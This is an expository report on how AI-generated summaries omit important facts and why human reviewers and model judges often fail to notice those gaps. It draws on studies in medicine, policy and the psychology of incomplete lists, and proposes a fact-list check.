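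The count also depends on whether researchers treat a fact as missing when it appears in the wrong section of the note. Of 40 rejected omissions that the team re-examined, the models had rejected ten because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. A doctor who reads only the medication list would call an allergy missing if the note mentions it under family history. Some other researchers count a fact as missing unless it is in the right section.

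### Disagreement over which facts matter

Even with a fixed instruction, reviewers have to agree on which facts are important. Researchers usually measure this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

The correction for chance agreement can be large. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, the two refuting models agreed on 86.2% of the candidates, but their kappa, which includes this correction, was only 0.44. Both models rejected most candidates, so they would often have agreed by chance.

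For example, if two graders each mark 100 of the 200 facts in a file as important, they would agree on half of the facts by chance. If they actually agree on 118, or 59%, kappa is (0.59 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.18. Fox and colleagues found this kappa for two models without a rubric. They found 0.66 with a rubric, which would correspond to agreement on 166 of the 200 facts.

In this example, a kappa of 0.18 means that the two graders' lists of 100 important facts share only 59. A digest that contains exactly the facts on one list has an omission rate of 0% by that list and 41% by the other. At a kappa of 0.66, the lists share 83 facts and the 41% rate falls to 17%. A rubric therefore greatly reduces the disagreement between graders, but the remaining disagreement is still as large as many of the omission rates in published studies.

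Asking experts to arbitrate does not remove the problem, because experts can disagree with each other. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Bergman and colleagues in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in clinical notes were genuine. Their agreement was 0.24 on a measure similar to kappa.

### What people leave out

An overseer choosing between an AI summary and a human one needs to know how much the human one would omit. Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025) compared the two directly in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*. Seven British family doctors wrote 70 simulated patient records, each covering ten visits. GPT-4 and a doctor who had not written the record each summarized it in about 100 words, following the same instructions. Three other doctors rated both summaries without being told which was which.

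The doctors' summaries scored higher overall, at 7.39 out of 10 against 7.00, but the AI summary did better in 25 of the 70 cases. GPT-4 also scored better on not leaving out important information. This seems to have made its summaries more cluttered. Raters agreed that there was no superfluous material in 91.9% of ratings of the doctors' summaries, but in only 40.5% of ratings of GPT-4's. The blinding was weak, since raters guessed the author correctly about 90% of the time, and a rater who recognises a machine's style may mark it up or down. The doctors took a median of seven minutes to read a record, and GPT-4 took 16 seconds to summarise one.

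Other comparisons point both ways:

- *Discharge summaries.* In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians at a Dutch hospital compared 292 pairs in April 2025. The AI versions were less complete, with a median of 4.5 out of 5 against 5, but more concise, and the total scores were equal.
- *Emergency handoff notes.* *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* reports average completeness of 4.00 for the model and 4.16 for physicians. The averages conceal a wider gap at the bottom: 8% of the ratings for the model's notes were 2 out of 5, against 2% for the physicians'.
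- *Outpatient notes.* In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, the AI notes scored 4.56 out of 5 for thoroughness and the clinicians' notes 3.94, though on only 18 pairs.

These are ratings, and a completeness rating of 4.5 doesn't show how many facts are missing. The best evidence on counts comes from Fox and colleagues, who audited human-written notes while building a test for model judges. They had hoped to use clinicians' notes from two public collections as the correct answers, so they checked 98 of them against the transcripts. All 98 contained material discrepancies, averaging 10.7 in the British notes and 7.1 in the American ones. Missing facts were the largest group in the 53 British notes, accounting for 574 of the 1,030 discrepancies of every grade, or about 11 missing facts per note.

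That 100% and the 31.3% for the AI scribes were measured differently, so they don't show that people do worse. The audit of human notes counted departures from everything material in the transcript, and a good clinician leaves some of that out on purpose. The AI notes went through a process designed to refute each suspected error. Fox and colleagues did not put any human notes through that process, so their audit can't show whether a scribe's note is better or worse than the one it replaces. The 98 human notes do show that a human-written summary is a poor standard for judging AI summaries. If an agency scores a model by how closely its summary matches an old staff briefing, it will penalise the model for including facts that the staff forgot.

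### Policy submissions and research articles

Evidence from outside medicine is thinner. In the best-known trial on policy documents, Amazon Web Services tested a model for the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's corporate regulator, in January and February 2024. The model summarised five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. According to the press account reprinted in Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*, the model was prompted for mentions of ASIC, recommendations and references to more regulation, with page numbers. Ten ASIC staff did the same task.

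Five other employees scored the summaries without being told that AI was involved, though three said afterwards that they had suspected it. *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (Information Age, 2024) reports that the staff summaries earned 61 of 75 points (81%) and the model's earned 35 (47%). The assessors complained that the model missed key points and made strange choices about what to highlight. The staff's lead was especially large in finding references to ASIC within a long document, which is close to what an overseer needs from a digest. The scores also covered coherence and length, so the model's 47% does not measure coverage alone.

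The trial is now mainly of historical interest. It used Llama2-70B, which the law firm Allens says Meta released in July 2023, and Amazon's team spent only a week tuning it. Stronger models had appeared before the trial ended. The method is still sound, because the trial used real submissions, staff worked from the same instructions, and assessors did not know what they were comparing.

In a more recent test, *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used documents whose contents they already knew. They started from a published review of 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. The review had classed 18 of the articles as substantial, because the plume was central to them or to their argument, and 84 as mentioning it in passing.

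When five AI tools searched for the articles, the best found 42 and all five together found 57. Much of the shortfall was due to limited access, since the best tool found 82 with a university library login. A policy official who asks an AI tool to survey the evidence on the open web may therefore lose more in the search than in the summary.

The researchers then gave three tools the full text of all 102 articles and asked each for a critical synthesis on ten themes.

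| Tool | Cited, of 102 articles | Cited, of 18 substantial articles | Omission rate, all articles | Omission rate, substantial articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) | 79 | 18 | 23% | 0% |
| NotebookLM (Gemini 3.5) | 41 | 16 | 60% | 11% |
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 27 | 13 | 74% | 28% |

The last column is the fairer measure, since a good synthesis should skip most passing mentions. By that measure these 2026 models did fairly well, although Claude Code got its perfect score by citing three-quarters of all the articles. In a separate task, all three tools correctly labelled the 18 substantial articles, but they also labelled 40% to 79% of the passing mentions as substantial. Codex labelled 84 of the 102 articles as substantial, and its agreement with the experts was barely better than chance (kappa 0.09). Such labels give it little basis for deciding which 27 articles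 to cite.

A citation doesn't guarantee that the synthesis conveys what matters in the cited article. One of the two experts who scored the results noted that none of the three syntheses recognised that Spain lies on the air's path from Africa, which is central to the debate over where the plume originates. All three also overstated how far the literature agrees, although the prompt told them not to claim a consensus without evidence. For policy work this may be the most harmful kind of omission, because an official who reads that experts agree has little reason to ask who dissents. The test covered one narrow subject in meteorology, and the prompt named several of the literature's known problems, which few officials could do for a subject they don't know.

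### What to settle before counting

A regulator measuring the omission rate of its own digests has to make several choices before anyone sees the results, because changing one afterwards could produce almost any rate.

The starting point is the full source set, which in the hospital case means all 3,000 pages, not just the 200 that the software selected. Someone who hasn't read the digest then has to list the important facts from the file and grade them by a written rubric. Two people should grade a sample separately, so that the regulator knows how much the rate depends on who does the grading.

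The regulator also needs a rule for partial cases. For instance, it might count the 71% match for children under five as present only if the digest gives both the figure and the age group, and as missing if the digest mentions it under an unrelated heading. Reviewers need a written threshold for reporting a gap. To compare the model with its staff, the regulator must have the same reviewers apply the same threshold to the staff's summaries.

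An omission rate should state what it is a percentage of. If the list has 40 facts, ten of them critical, and the digest omits six facts, including one critical fact, the omission rate is 15% of all facts, 10% of critical facts and 100% of digests. All three are correct, but the official deciding on the referral software probably cares most about the rate for critical facts.

Finally, a test of only a few digests can't measure the failure rate precisely. The failure rate among the 115 notes that Fox and colleagues re-examined was 27.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 20.5% to 36.6%. That interval is too wide to distinguish two products whose failure rates differ by ten percentage points. If a regulator checks 30 digests and finds every critical fact in all of them, the true share of digests that lack one could still be almost 10%.

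## Why readers do not notice what a summary leaves out

Two things could explain why people miss the gaps in a summary. One is blindness to absence, where a reader may spot a false figure but not notice that a figure is missing. The other is under-checking, where a reader may check AI output too little overall and so miss both false statements and gaps.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If readers cannot see what is missing, telling an official to read the digest more carefully will achieve little, and the official needs something that makes the gap visible. If readers check too little, then more time, easier checks and personal accountability should help them find errors of both kinds. The evidence comes mainly from psychology experiments, medicine and paid online work, so it applies only indirectly to a regulator's office.

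### Fault trees with missing branches

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment on how people judge an incomplete list of risks. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the ways a system can fail, with main causes as branches and more detailed causes beneath them. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the design and figures.

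The tree showed why a car might fail to start. It had six branches for specific causes (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

Two groups of students saw a tree with three branches missing. Students with the full tree attributed 39.0% of failures to the starting system, the ignition and mischief, and another 7.8% to other problems. Students without those branches should therefore have put 46.8% under "all other problems". They put 14.0% there and spread the rest over the branches they could see. The researchers later repeated the test with professional car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

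| Group | People | Branches missing | Share put under "other" | Share that belonged there | Missing share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 93 | None | 7.8% | | |
| Students | 29 | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| Students | 26 | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics | 13 | None | 6.0% | | |
| Mechanics | 16 | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

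The last column shows the percentage of the missing branches' share that people moved into "other". For the first group with a pruned tree, this is (14.0 − 7.8) ÷ (46.8 − 7.8), or 16%.

All participants had read in the instructions that the main categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". This warning resembles a line under an AI digest saying that it may omit important information. The experiment had no group without the warning, so it may have helped a little, but participants still failed to notice most of the missing share.

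A second study found the same pattern. More worryingly, it also found that people who saw a pruned tree judged the overall chance of a starting failure to be lower than people who saw the full tree did. A digest that leaves out three of a product's failure modes might likewise make the product seem safer, even to an official who knows that digests are incomplete.

Psychologists disagree about the cause. Slovic and colleagues concluded that people did not think of what they were not shown. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* proposes instead that people start by giving every listed item an equal share and then adjust too little. With four boxes, an equal share is 25%. Both groups of students with pruned trees put less than 25% under "other", although the right answers were far higher, so an equal start is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It could still be part of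 the explanation, particularly if people also spread their estimates over the smaller causes listed under each branch.

If people do start by giving each category an equal share, the headings in a summary affect their judgement even when no fact is missing. Suppose a model gives "slow screens", "duplicate referrals" and "login faults" a heading each, and puts every danger to patients under a fourth. Readers may then treat danger to patients as a quarter of the problem.

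The students had no file to open and could rely only on what they knew about cars, so the experiment tests whether an incomplete list prompts people to think of what is missing. Most people know more about cars that won't start than a new official knows about referral software, which suggests that the official would think of even less of what was left out.

### Errors that physicians left in AI drafts

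Biro and colleagues, whose audit of AI scribes found that most errors were omissions, also tested in 2025 whether physicians catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area each reviewed 18 drafts, of which 14 were sound. As Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports, the other four contained these errors:

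- a typing error in the name of a medicine
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccines
- no recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a generic reply about stomach viruses to a message describing a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

The medicine and vaccine drafts contained errors. The clot and ketoacidosis drafts left out an urgent warning, although the ketoacidosis draft also pointed to the wrong illness.

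In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the 20 physicians missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only one physician corrected them all. Only five flagged the ketoacidosis omission.

Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the draft and still left the error in. Improving a draft's wording is apparently a different task from checking it against the patient's message, and an official who tidies up a digest before passing it on may feel they have reviewed it.

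At most seven of the 20 physicians corrected either the wrong medicine name or the old vaccine guidance, and five flagged the ketoacidosis omission. If blindness to absence were the explanation, we would expect a much larger difference. The result favours under-checking instead, and it agrees with the experiment that Fox and colleagues cite, in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other planted errors.

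But four drafts are too few to rule out a moderate difference between the two kinds of error. The errors also differed in importance. A physician might notice a misspelled medicine, decide the patient will understand, and leave it, and the study would count that as a miss. Because all 20 physicians worked from AI drafts, the results don't show how many would have overlooked the ketoacidosis if they had written the reply themselves.

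After using the tool, 95% of the physicians called its drafts helpful, 90% said they trusted them and 75% thought them safe to use. The researchers suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, better summarisers could make reviewers worse at catching errors. Physicians in this study saw a faulty draft about one time in five. An official whose digests lack a critical fact one time in 50 could read dozens of good ones in a row, and would have good reason to relax before a bad one arrived.

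### When correcting the AI takes effort

The task in *Bias in the Loop* (2025) is closer to compliance work. Its 2,784 participants, recruited online, each checked greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from ten tables in company reports. They were typically shown the emissions for a certain year and category "according to the AI" and had to say whether the figure was correct. Experts had established the right answers beforehand.

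Participants were less likely to correct a wrong figure when the correction took extra effort, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They were also less likely to do so if they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The researchers surveyed participants' attitudes a week before inviting them to the task, so that the survey would not influence their work.

People may have let errors stand in this task because correcting them took effort. Failure to notice omissions can't be the reason, since every error was a wrong value on the page. The participants had the right table in front of them and needed only to read and replace a number. If extra effort puts people off when the correction is this easy, it will probably put them off more when they have to search a long file for something the summary left out.

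The result on attitudes suggests that an agency could underestimate a new summarising tool's errors if it judges the tool by how many corrections volunteers make. The staff who volunteer to try the tool are probably those who think well of AI, and they may be the least likely to correct it.

A regulator with a legal duty to get the answer right might check more than online workers earning £1.95 for a short task, who have little at stake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome.

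Some people intend not to check summaries. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) presents CoSLR, a system that helps researchers carry out systematic literature reviews, which use an explicit method to find and assess the published evidence on a question. The system stops at mandatory checkpoints until the researcher makes a decision. After using it for a short time, 22 of 63 participants (35%) said they would trust its summaries and reports without further human checking.

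The answer from those 22 participants expresses trust, but the survey did not test whether they would miss more gaps than the others. The participants included postgraduate students and people from industry as well as researchers. Even so, the answer is surprising, because a missed study can change a systematic review's conclusion. A checkpoint can force someone to click "approve", but the record of that click doesn't show whether they opened a single article. Agencies that rely on a signature to prove human review have the same problem.

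### Checks that only confirm the summary

Even readers who check can become more confident in a wrong answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Participants judged answers from GPT-4, knowing that it was usually but not always right.

In one experiment, participants read long answers from GPT-4 and then researched the claims online. Half also received structured guidance from GPT-4 on how to evaluate its answer. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that supports what one already believes, fits this result better than a simple failure to check, since the participants had made an effort to research the claims.

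A summary encourages this habit by supplying the search terms. An official checking the digest of the hospital file would look up the March trial and find the 94% match, then look up the April switch-off and find that too. Each successful search makes the digest seem more reliable, but a digest that left out the 9 May update would pass the same checks. Unless accurate digests also tend to be more complete, even thirty successful searches should not change the official's estimate of the chance that something serious is missing.

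The other experiment tested a remedy. Its 192 participants answered hard questions with the help of GPT-4, which was right on 75% of them. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate on questions where the model was wrong, but not overall.

It is hard to raise overall accuracy when the model is already mostly correct. If a protocol raises accuracy by 12 percentage points on the quarter of questions that the model gets wrong, it adds three points overall, and a loss of four points on the other three-quarters cancels that gain. A regulator might still want the protocol. Approving unsafe software can do far more harm than querying a safe product, so average accuracy, which counts both mistakes equally, is the wrong measure.

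Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both people and models working alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They may have talked longer about the questions they found hardest, but the pattern also fits a strategy of answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. Someone using that strategy would correct a summary only where they already knew the missing fact.

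A one-sided summary can influence readers even when it shares the page with other material. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, some had one that stressed harms, and some had none. Attitudes were about a quarter of a standard deviation closer to the summary's side than when the page had no summary, whether the summary stressed benefits or harms.

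The two summaries pushed people in opposite directions on the same topics, so readers evidently didn't fully allow for the side they hadn't been shown, although moving towards new information isn't a mistake in itself. The benefit summaries had more effect on people who knew less about the topic. Placing the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle made only a small difference to attitudes and no significant difference to support for policies, so moving a summary to the end of a briefing pack is unlikely to help much.

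If readers need background knowledge to notice gaps, regular use of summaries might slowly weaken their ability to do so. Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search*, found that people gained shallower knowledge of a topic from a language model's synthesis than from ordinary web search. Shallower knowledge would plausibly make omissions harder to notice, though this is an inference.

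### How far expertise protects a reader

Most of the people in these experiments were not experts doing their own work, and experts may do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed 37 studies of people using AI to analyse data or make decisions. Nine found automation bias and four did not. The bias tended to be weaker or absent when experts worked on tasks from their own field.

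A count of nine against four doesn't measure the size of the effects, and studies with similar designs had conflicting results about experts too. Still, the survey gives a good reason why experts might resist, which is that they can often decide from the raw data. A doctor, for example, can choose a treatment from a patient's measurements without an explanation of the AI's recommendation. An official who has only a digest can't do this, however expert they are.

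Having the raw data is not always enough either. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
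|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience more than doubled the share of correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong, but the most experienced readers were still right less than half the time, even though they could see the whole image. The researchers invented the suggestions and made 30% of the later ones wrong, so the figures don't predict error rates with a real product. The experiment also tested misleading advice rather than missing advice.

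Expertise gave a similar partial protection in the fault-tree results. Slovic and colleagues report that mechanics recovered 41% of the missing share, compared with 16% for students who saw the same pruned tree, yet describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people. The two groups included only 29 mechanics, so the size of that advantage is uncertain, but later work also found that knowledge helps. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still did not adjust completely. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* also found that the bias shrinks with knowledge, although leading experts in decision analysis remained susceptible to it.

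Safety assessors have particular reason to doubt that experience will help them notice omissions. Strigini (1996) argues in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits* that experts find flaws in a design or an analysis largely by recognising cues. They judge whether a fault tree is complete by comparing it with others they have seen and with the omissions they have learned to expect. An assessor who has read fifty supplier files might notice that a summary gives no results for separate age groups, because such files usually contain them, but would have no cue that it had left out an unusual event, such as an update that quietly restored a module.

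Experts also need practice with feedback to develop this kind of recognition. Strigini lists the conditions: a large enough sample of similar problems, some way of learning the correct answers, and information that is relevant to them. Digests make the second condition hard to meet. An official who approves a product on an incomplete digest may never learn what it left out, and will count the case as a success. Evaluators of new AI systems also have trouble with the first condition, because few earlier systems may be similar enough to show what a complete set of test records looks like.

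### What each explanation predicts for design

The two explanations make different predictions about common ways of improving review.

| Change | If readers are blind to absence | If readers check too little |
|---|---|---|
| More time with the digest and the file | Readers find more false statements but few more gaps | Readers find more of both |
| A named official answers for mistakes | Little effect on gaps | Readers find more of both |
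| A link from each statement to its source page | No direct effect on gaps | Readers find more false statements, and some gaps if they read around the linked passage |
| A list of facts that the digest should contain | Readers find more gaps | Helps only if the list makes checking easier or someone requires its use |

Links to sources deserve some caution because they are convenient and look like a safeguard. They lead the reader to the passages the model used, but an omitted fact may be on a page that no link points to. Given Recchia and colleagues' result, an agency should also consider whether working links will make officials more confident in an incomplete summary.

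For short documents, the evidence suggests that readers miss omissions mainly because they check too little. The physicians missed errors of both kinds at similar rates, and the people reading emissions tables left visible errors uncorrected when fixing them took more effort. For long files, the difficulty of noticing what is absent probably matters much more. The fault-tree experiment is the closest parallel, since its participants also had to think of the missing items without seeing them.

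Both can be true because a reader has to do two things to catch an omission. They have to check at all, and the check has to lead them to the missing fact. If a is the chance that they check and b is the chance that a check reveals the omission, the detection rate is:

**d = a × b**

Checking too little makes a small, and failing to notice what is missing makes b small. With a short patient message, b is fairly high, because anyone who rereads the message sees the child's symptoms. With a 3,000-page source, b may be tiny. The invented figures below illustrate how the best remedy changes with the length of the source.

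| | Chance of checking (a) | Chance that the check reveals the gap (b) | Detection rate (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short message, current practice | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| Short message, everyone checks | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| Long file, current practice | 50% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Long file, everyone checks | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Long file, half check with a list of expected facts | 50% | 60% | 30% |

If everyone checks, the detection rate doubles in both settings, but they still miss 95% of the omissions in the long file. A rule that officials must review every digest could therefore work well for short correspondence but achieve almost nothing for a supplier's file. A list of expected facts catches far more omissions in the supplier's file, even if only half the officials use it, as long as the missing fact is on the list.

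An agency could test which explanation holds for its own staff by giving them summaries with equal numbers of planted omissions and false statements, matched for importance. It would vary the length of the file and the time allowed. If extra time helps staff find the false statements but not the omissions, a stricter duty to review won't solve the problem.

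## Whether a second model can find what the first one left out

Officials are unlikely to discover what a summary of a long file leaves out by reading the summary, so an agency might use a second language model to look for omissions. This model judge returns a verdict, a score or a list of problems. It can cost less than a cent per document, which makes it attractive to an office that produces thousands of summaries.

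Model judges are fairly good at finding statements that the source doesn't support. But when asked whether anything is missing, a judge, like a human checker, has no specific statement to look up, and it usually has to answer in one short reply.

### Missing lines in poems, numbers and code

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) found in *AbsenceBench* that language models struggle to identify missing text even when they have the complete original beside the shortened copy. They removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and records of code changes, then asked 14 models to list exactly the missing lines. An ordinary file-comparison program does this almost instantly.

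The researchers scored the answers with F1, a measure that falls when a model overlooks missing lines or reports lines that are not missing. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2%. It did well on numbers (95.4%) and poems (87.3%) but badly on code (30.9%). When the researchers added foreign lines instead of removing lines, the three models they tested scored nearly 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. Scores were 56.9% lower on average when the task was to find omissions.

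Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models relate one part of a text to another. As a model processes a word, it compares that word with "keys" that represent the other pieces of text. A deleted line has no key, so the comparison can't find it. When the researchers put a visible marker wherever a line was missing, scores rose by 35.7% on average, which supports this explanation. Markers don't help check a summary, because someone would have to know where the gaps were to add them.

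Newer models do better on the simple cases. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper on making such tests reproducible, reports that Claude Sonnet 4 scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers. On code, it scored 23% in one rebuilt version of the test and 45% in the other. So attention is not a fixed barrier to finding gaps, at least when a model can compare two texts line by line. But a summary is meant to reword its source and omit most of it, so a judge has to separate the harmful gaps from many harmless ones.

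### Five hundred notes with one known change

Fox and colleagues tested judges on this harder task, using notes of medical consultations. They needed pairs of notes with one known difference. A language model listed the facts in each consultation from the transcript alone, and the list then went through three further checks for errors. On 27 consultations whose authors had written their own lists, this procedure recovered 646 of 650 facts. The team then used the lists to repair clinicians' notes, and made one change to each repaired note to produce a flawed copy.

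In 298 of the 500 pairs, the flawed note lacks a fact, and in the other 202 it contains an added or altered one. Only 71 of 126 attempts to delete every trace of a fact passed verification. The other 55 failed mostly because the fact was still somewhere in the note or the text no longer read naturally. The benchmark therefore also includes omissions that leave a fragment of the fact, or a full restatement of it, elsewhere in the note.

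The team built eight judges by combining three choices: whether to check only that the transcript supports the note or also that the note is complete, whether to answer yes or no or give a score out of ten, and whether to ask once or eight times. They measured how often each judge rated the flawed note below its clean twin:

**paired score = share of pairs ranked correctly + ½ × share of ties**

A judge would score 0.5 by guessing. One of the eight judges ranked 27% of the omission pairs correctly and gave both notes the same score in another 63%. Ties count as half, so its paired score was 0.27 + 0.315 = 0.585.

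| What the judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Paired score, commissions | Paired score, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
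| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The judges in the first four rows were not told to look for omissions, so it is unsurprising that they failed to find them. The last four judges were told to look, and the best of them still reached only 0.634.

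The paired score also overstates how well a judge would do in practice, because a real overseer has no clean version of the note for comparison. The last two columns show the results when a judge sees one note by itself. The yes/no judges that checked completeness flagged at most about 42% of the notes with an omission, but they also flagged 32% of the clean notes. If 15 of every 100 notes have an omission, a flag from such a judge raises the chance that a note has one from 15% to only about 19%.

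The team found the same imbalance when it ran two of the designs on a Google Gemini model, which scored 0.951 and 0.961 on commissions but 0.551 and 0.683 on omissions. The better of these two judges did detect about a fifth of the notes with an omission, with a false-alarm rate below 4%. Models from more than one company therefore have this weakness, but its size depends on the model.

### Rewording, voting and automatic prompt-writing

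Fox and colleagues work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, and one of the judges they tested was their own commercial product. Its instructions included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line lowered the judge's detection rate from 16.4% to 13.1% of the notes with an omission, while replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised the rate to 25.6%. The false-alarm rate was 12.1% with all three wordings, too high for the judge to be a good detector with any of them. Still, an agency that buys a judge should ask to see its instructions, since a product may be designed to ignore omissions.

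Asking a judge eight times and combining the answers raised the paired score by only 0.036 on average. This fits the earlier evidence that judges tend to make the same errors, and here all eight answers came from the same model.

The team also used a program called GEPA to search for a better prompt. GEPA tries a prompt on examples, rewrites it in response to the mistakes and keeps versions that score higher. In the main search, the best new prompt for an ordinary judge raised the score by 0.004 on consultations not used in the search, far less than the variation between runs.

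An earlier search had produced a prompt that told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. The prompt scored only 0.549, but the judge had to answer without reasoning first, so it could hardly follow the instruction. Once the judge could reason before answering, the same prompt became one of the two methods that worked.

More reasoning also raised an ordinary prompt's score on omissions, from 0.570 to 0.670 in a smaller set of pairs. Scores on commissions rose too, so the difference between the two kinds of error remained.

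### Wrong entries and missing entries in answer keys

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern outside medicine. They studied 240 answer keys, each a list of the words that can express a certain meaning. They added two wrong words to a key, removed two correct ones or left it unchanged, and then asked a model to correct it.

| Reviewing model | Planted wrong words caught | Planted omissions found | Unneeded additions per correct key |
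|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 5.46 |

The largest model found more of the missing words, but it also proposed about five times as many unneeded ones. An overseer who chooses the judge that reports the most gaps could likewise end up with one that reports many false gaps.

Whether two words are synonyms is a matter of opinion, so the researchers repeated the test with lists of 15 words and mechanical rules such as "contains a double letter". GPT-5.1, a model from OpenAI, caught 94.3% of the planted wrong words and 63.6% of the omissions. However, it also proposed removing words from 64.0% of the correct keys and adding words to 54.4% of them. Its detection rate for wrong words was therefore 30.3 percentage points above its false-alarm rate. For omissions the difference was 9.2 points, with an interval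 that included zero.

This imbalance affects any process that relies on repeated review. If each round removes wrong entries but recovers no missing ones, the text becomes more accurate but no more complete. After three rounds of AI review, overseers may have more reason to trust what a digest contains, but no more reason to think it covers everything it should.

Chen and colleagues also found a way around the problem when a clear rule exists. Three Qwen models had F1 scores of 26% to 48% when asked to list the words that satisfied a rule. When the researchers instead asked for a short program to test each word and ran it on the list, F1 was at least 97.8%. Turning on reasoning also raised GPT-5.1's F1 for listing the words directly, from 67.3% to 97.6%. A compliance team could use the program approach for requirements such as "report every incident that involved an injury", by having software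 apply the rule to each record. But no simple rule identifies everything a regulator would want to know about a new product.

### Listing the facts before looking at the summary

The fact-list check replaces the open question with many small ones. Consider an invented audit memo about a payments firm:

> From January to June, the firm opened 8,400 business accounts. Auditors sampled 200 and found complete identity checks for 194. All six failures came from one reseller, Calder. The firm suspended Calder on 3 July. It has not rechecked the other 310 accounts that Calder opened. The next audit is due in March.

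A model condenses it to two sentences:

> Auditors sampled 200 of the 8,400 business accounts opened from January to June and found complete identity checks for 194. All six failures came from one reseller, which the firm has suspended.

A judge that only checks whether the memo supports each statement will pass this digest. In the version that Fox and colleagues designed, the fact-list check would proceed as follows:

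1. A model reads the memo, but not the digest, and lists the important facts one at a time.
2. Another pass removes unsupported or duplicate facts and uses a written rubric to grade the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. For each remaining fact, a model answers whether the digest contains it fully, partly or not at all.
4. A further pass takes a second look at every fact that the model marked absent.
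5. Software flags the digest if any critical fact is still absent.

| Fact in the memo | Grade | In the digest? |
|---|---|---|
| 194 of 200 sampled accounts had complete identity checks | Critical | Fully |
| All six failures came from Calder | Supporting | Partly, without the name |
| The firm suspended Calder on 3 July | Supporting | Partly, without the name or date |
| The firm has not rechecked Calder's other 310 accounts | Critical | Not at all |
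| The next audit is due in March | Supporting | Not at all |

The software flags the digest because of the 310 accounts. The missing audit date would not trigger a flag by itself.

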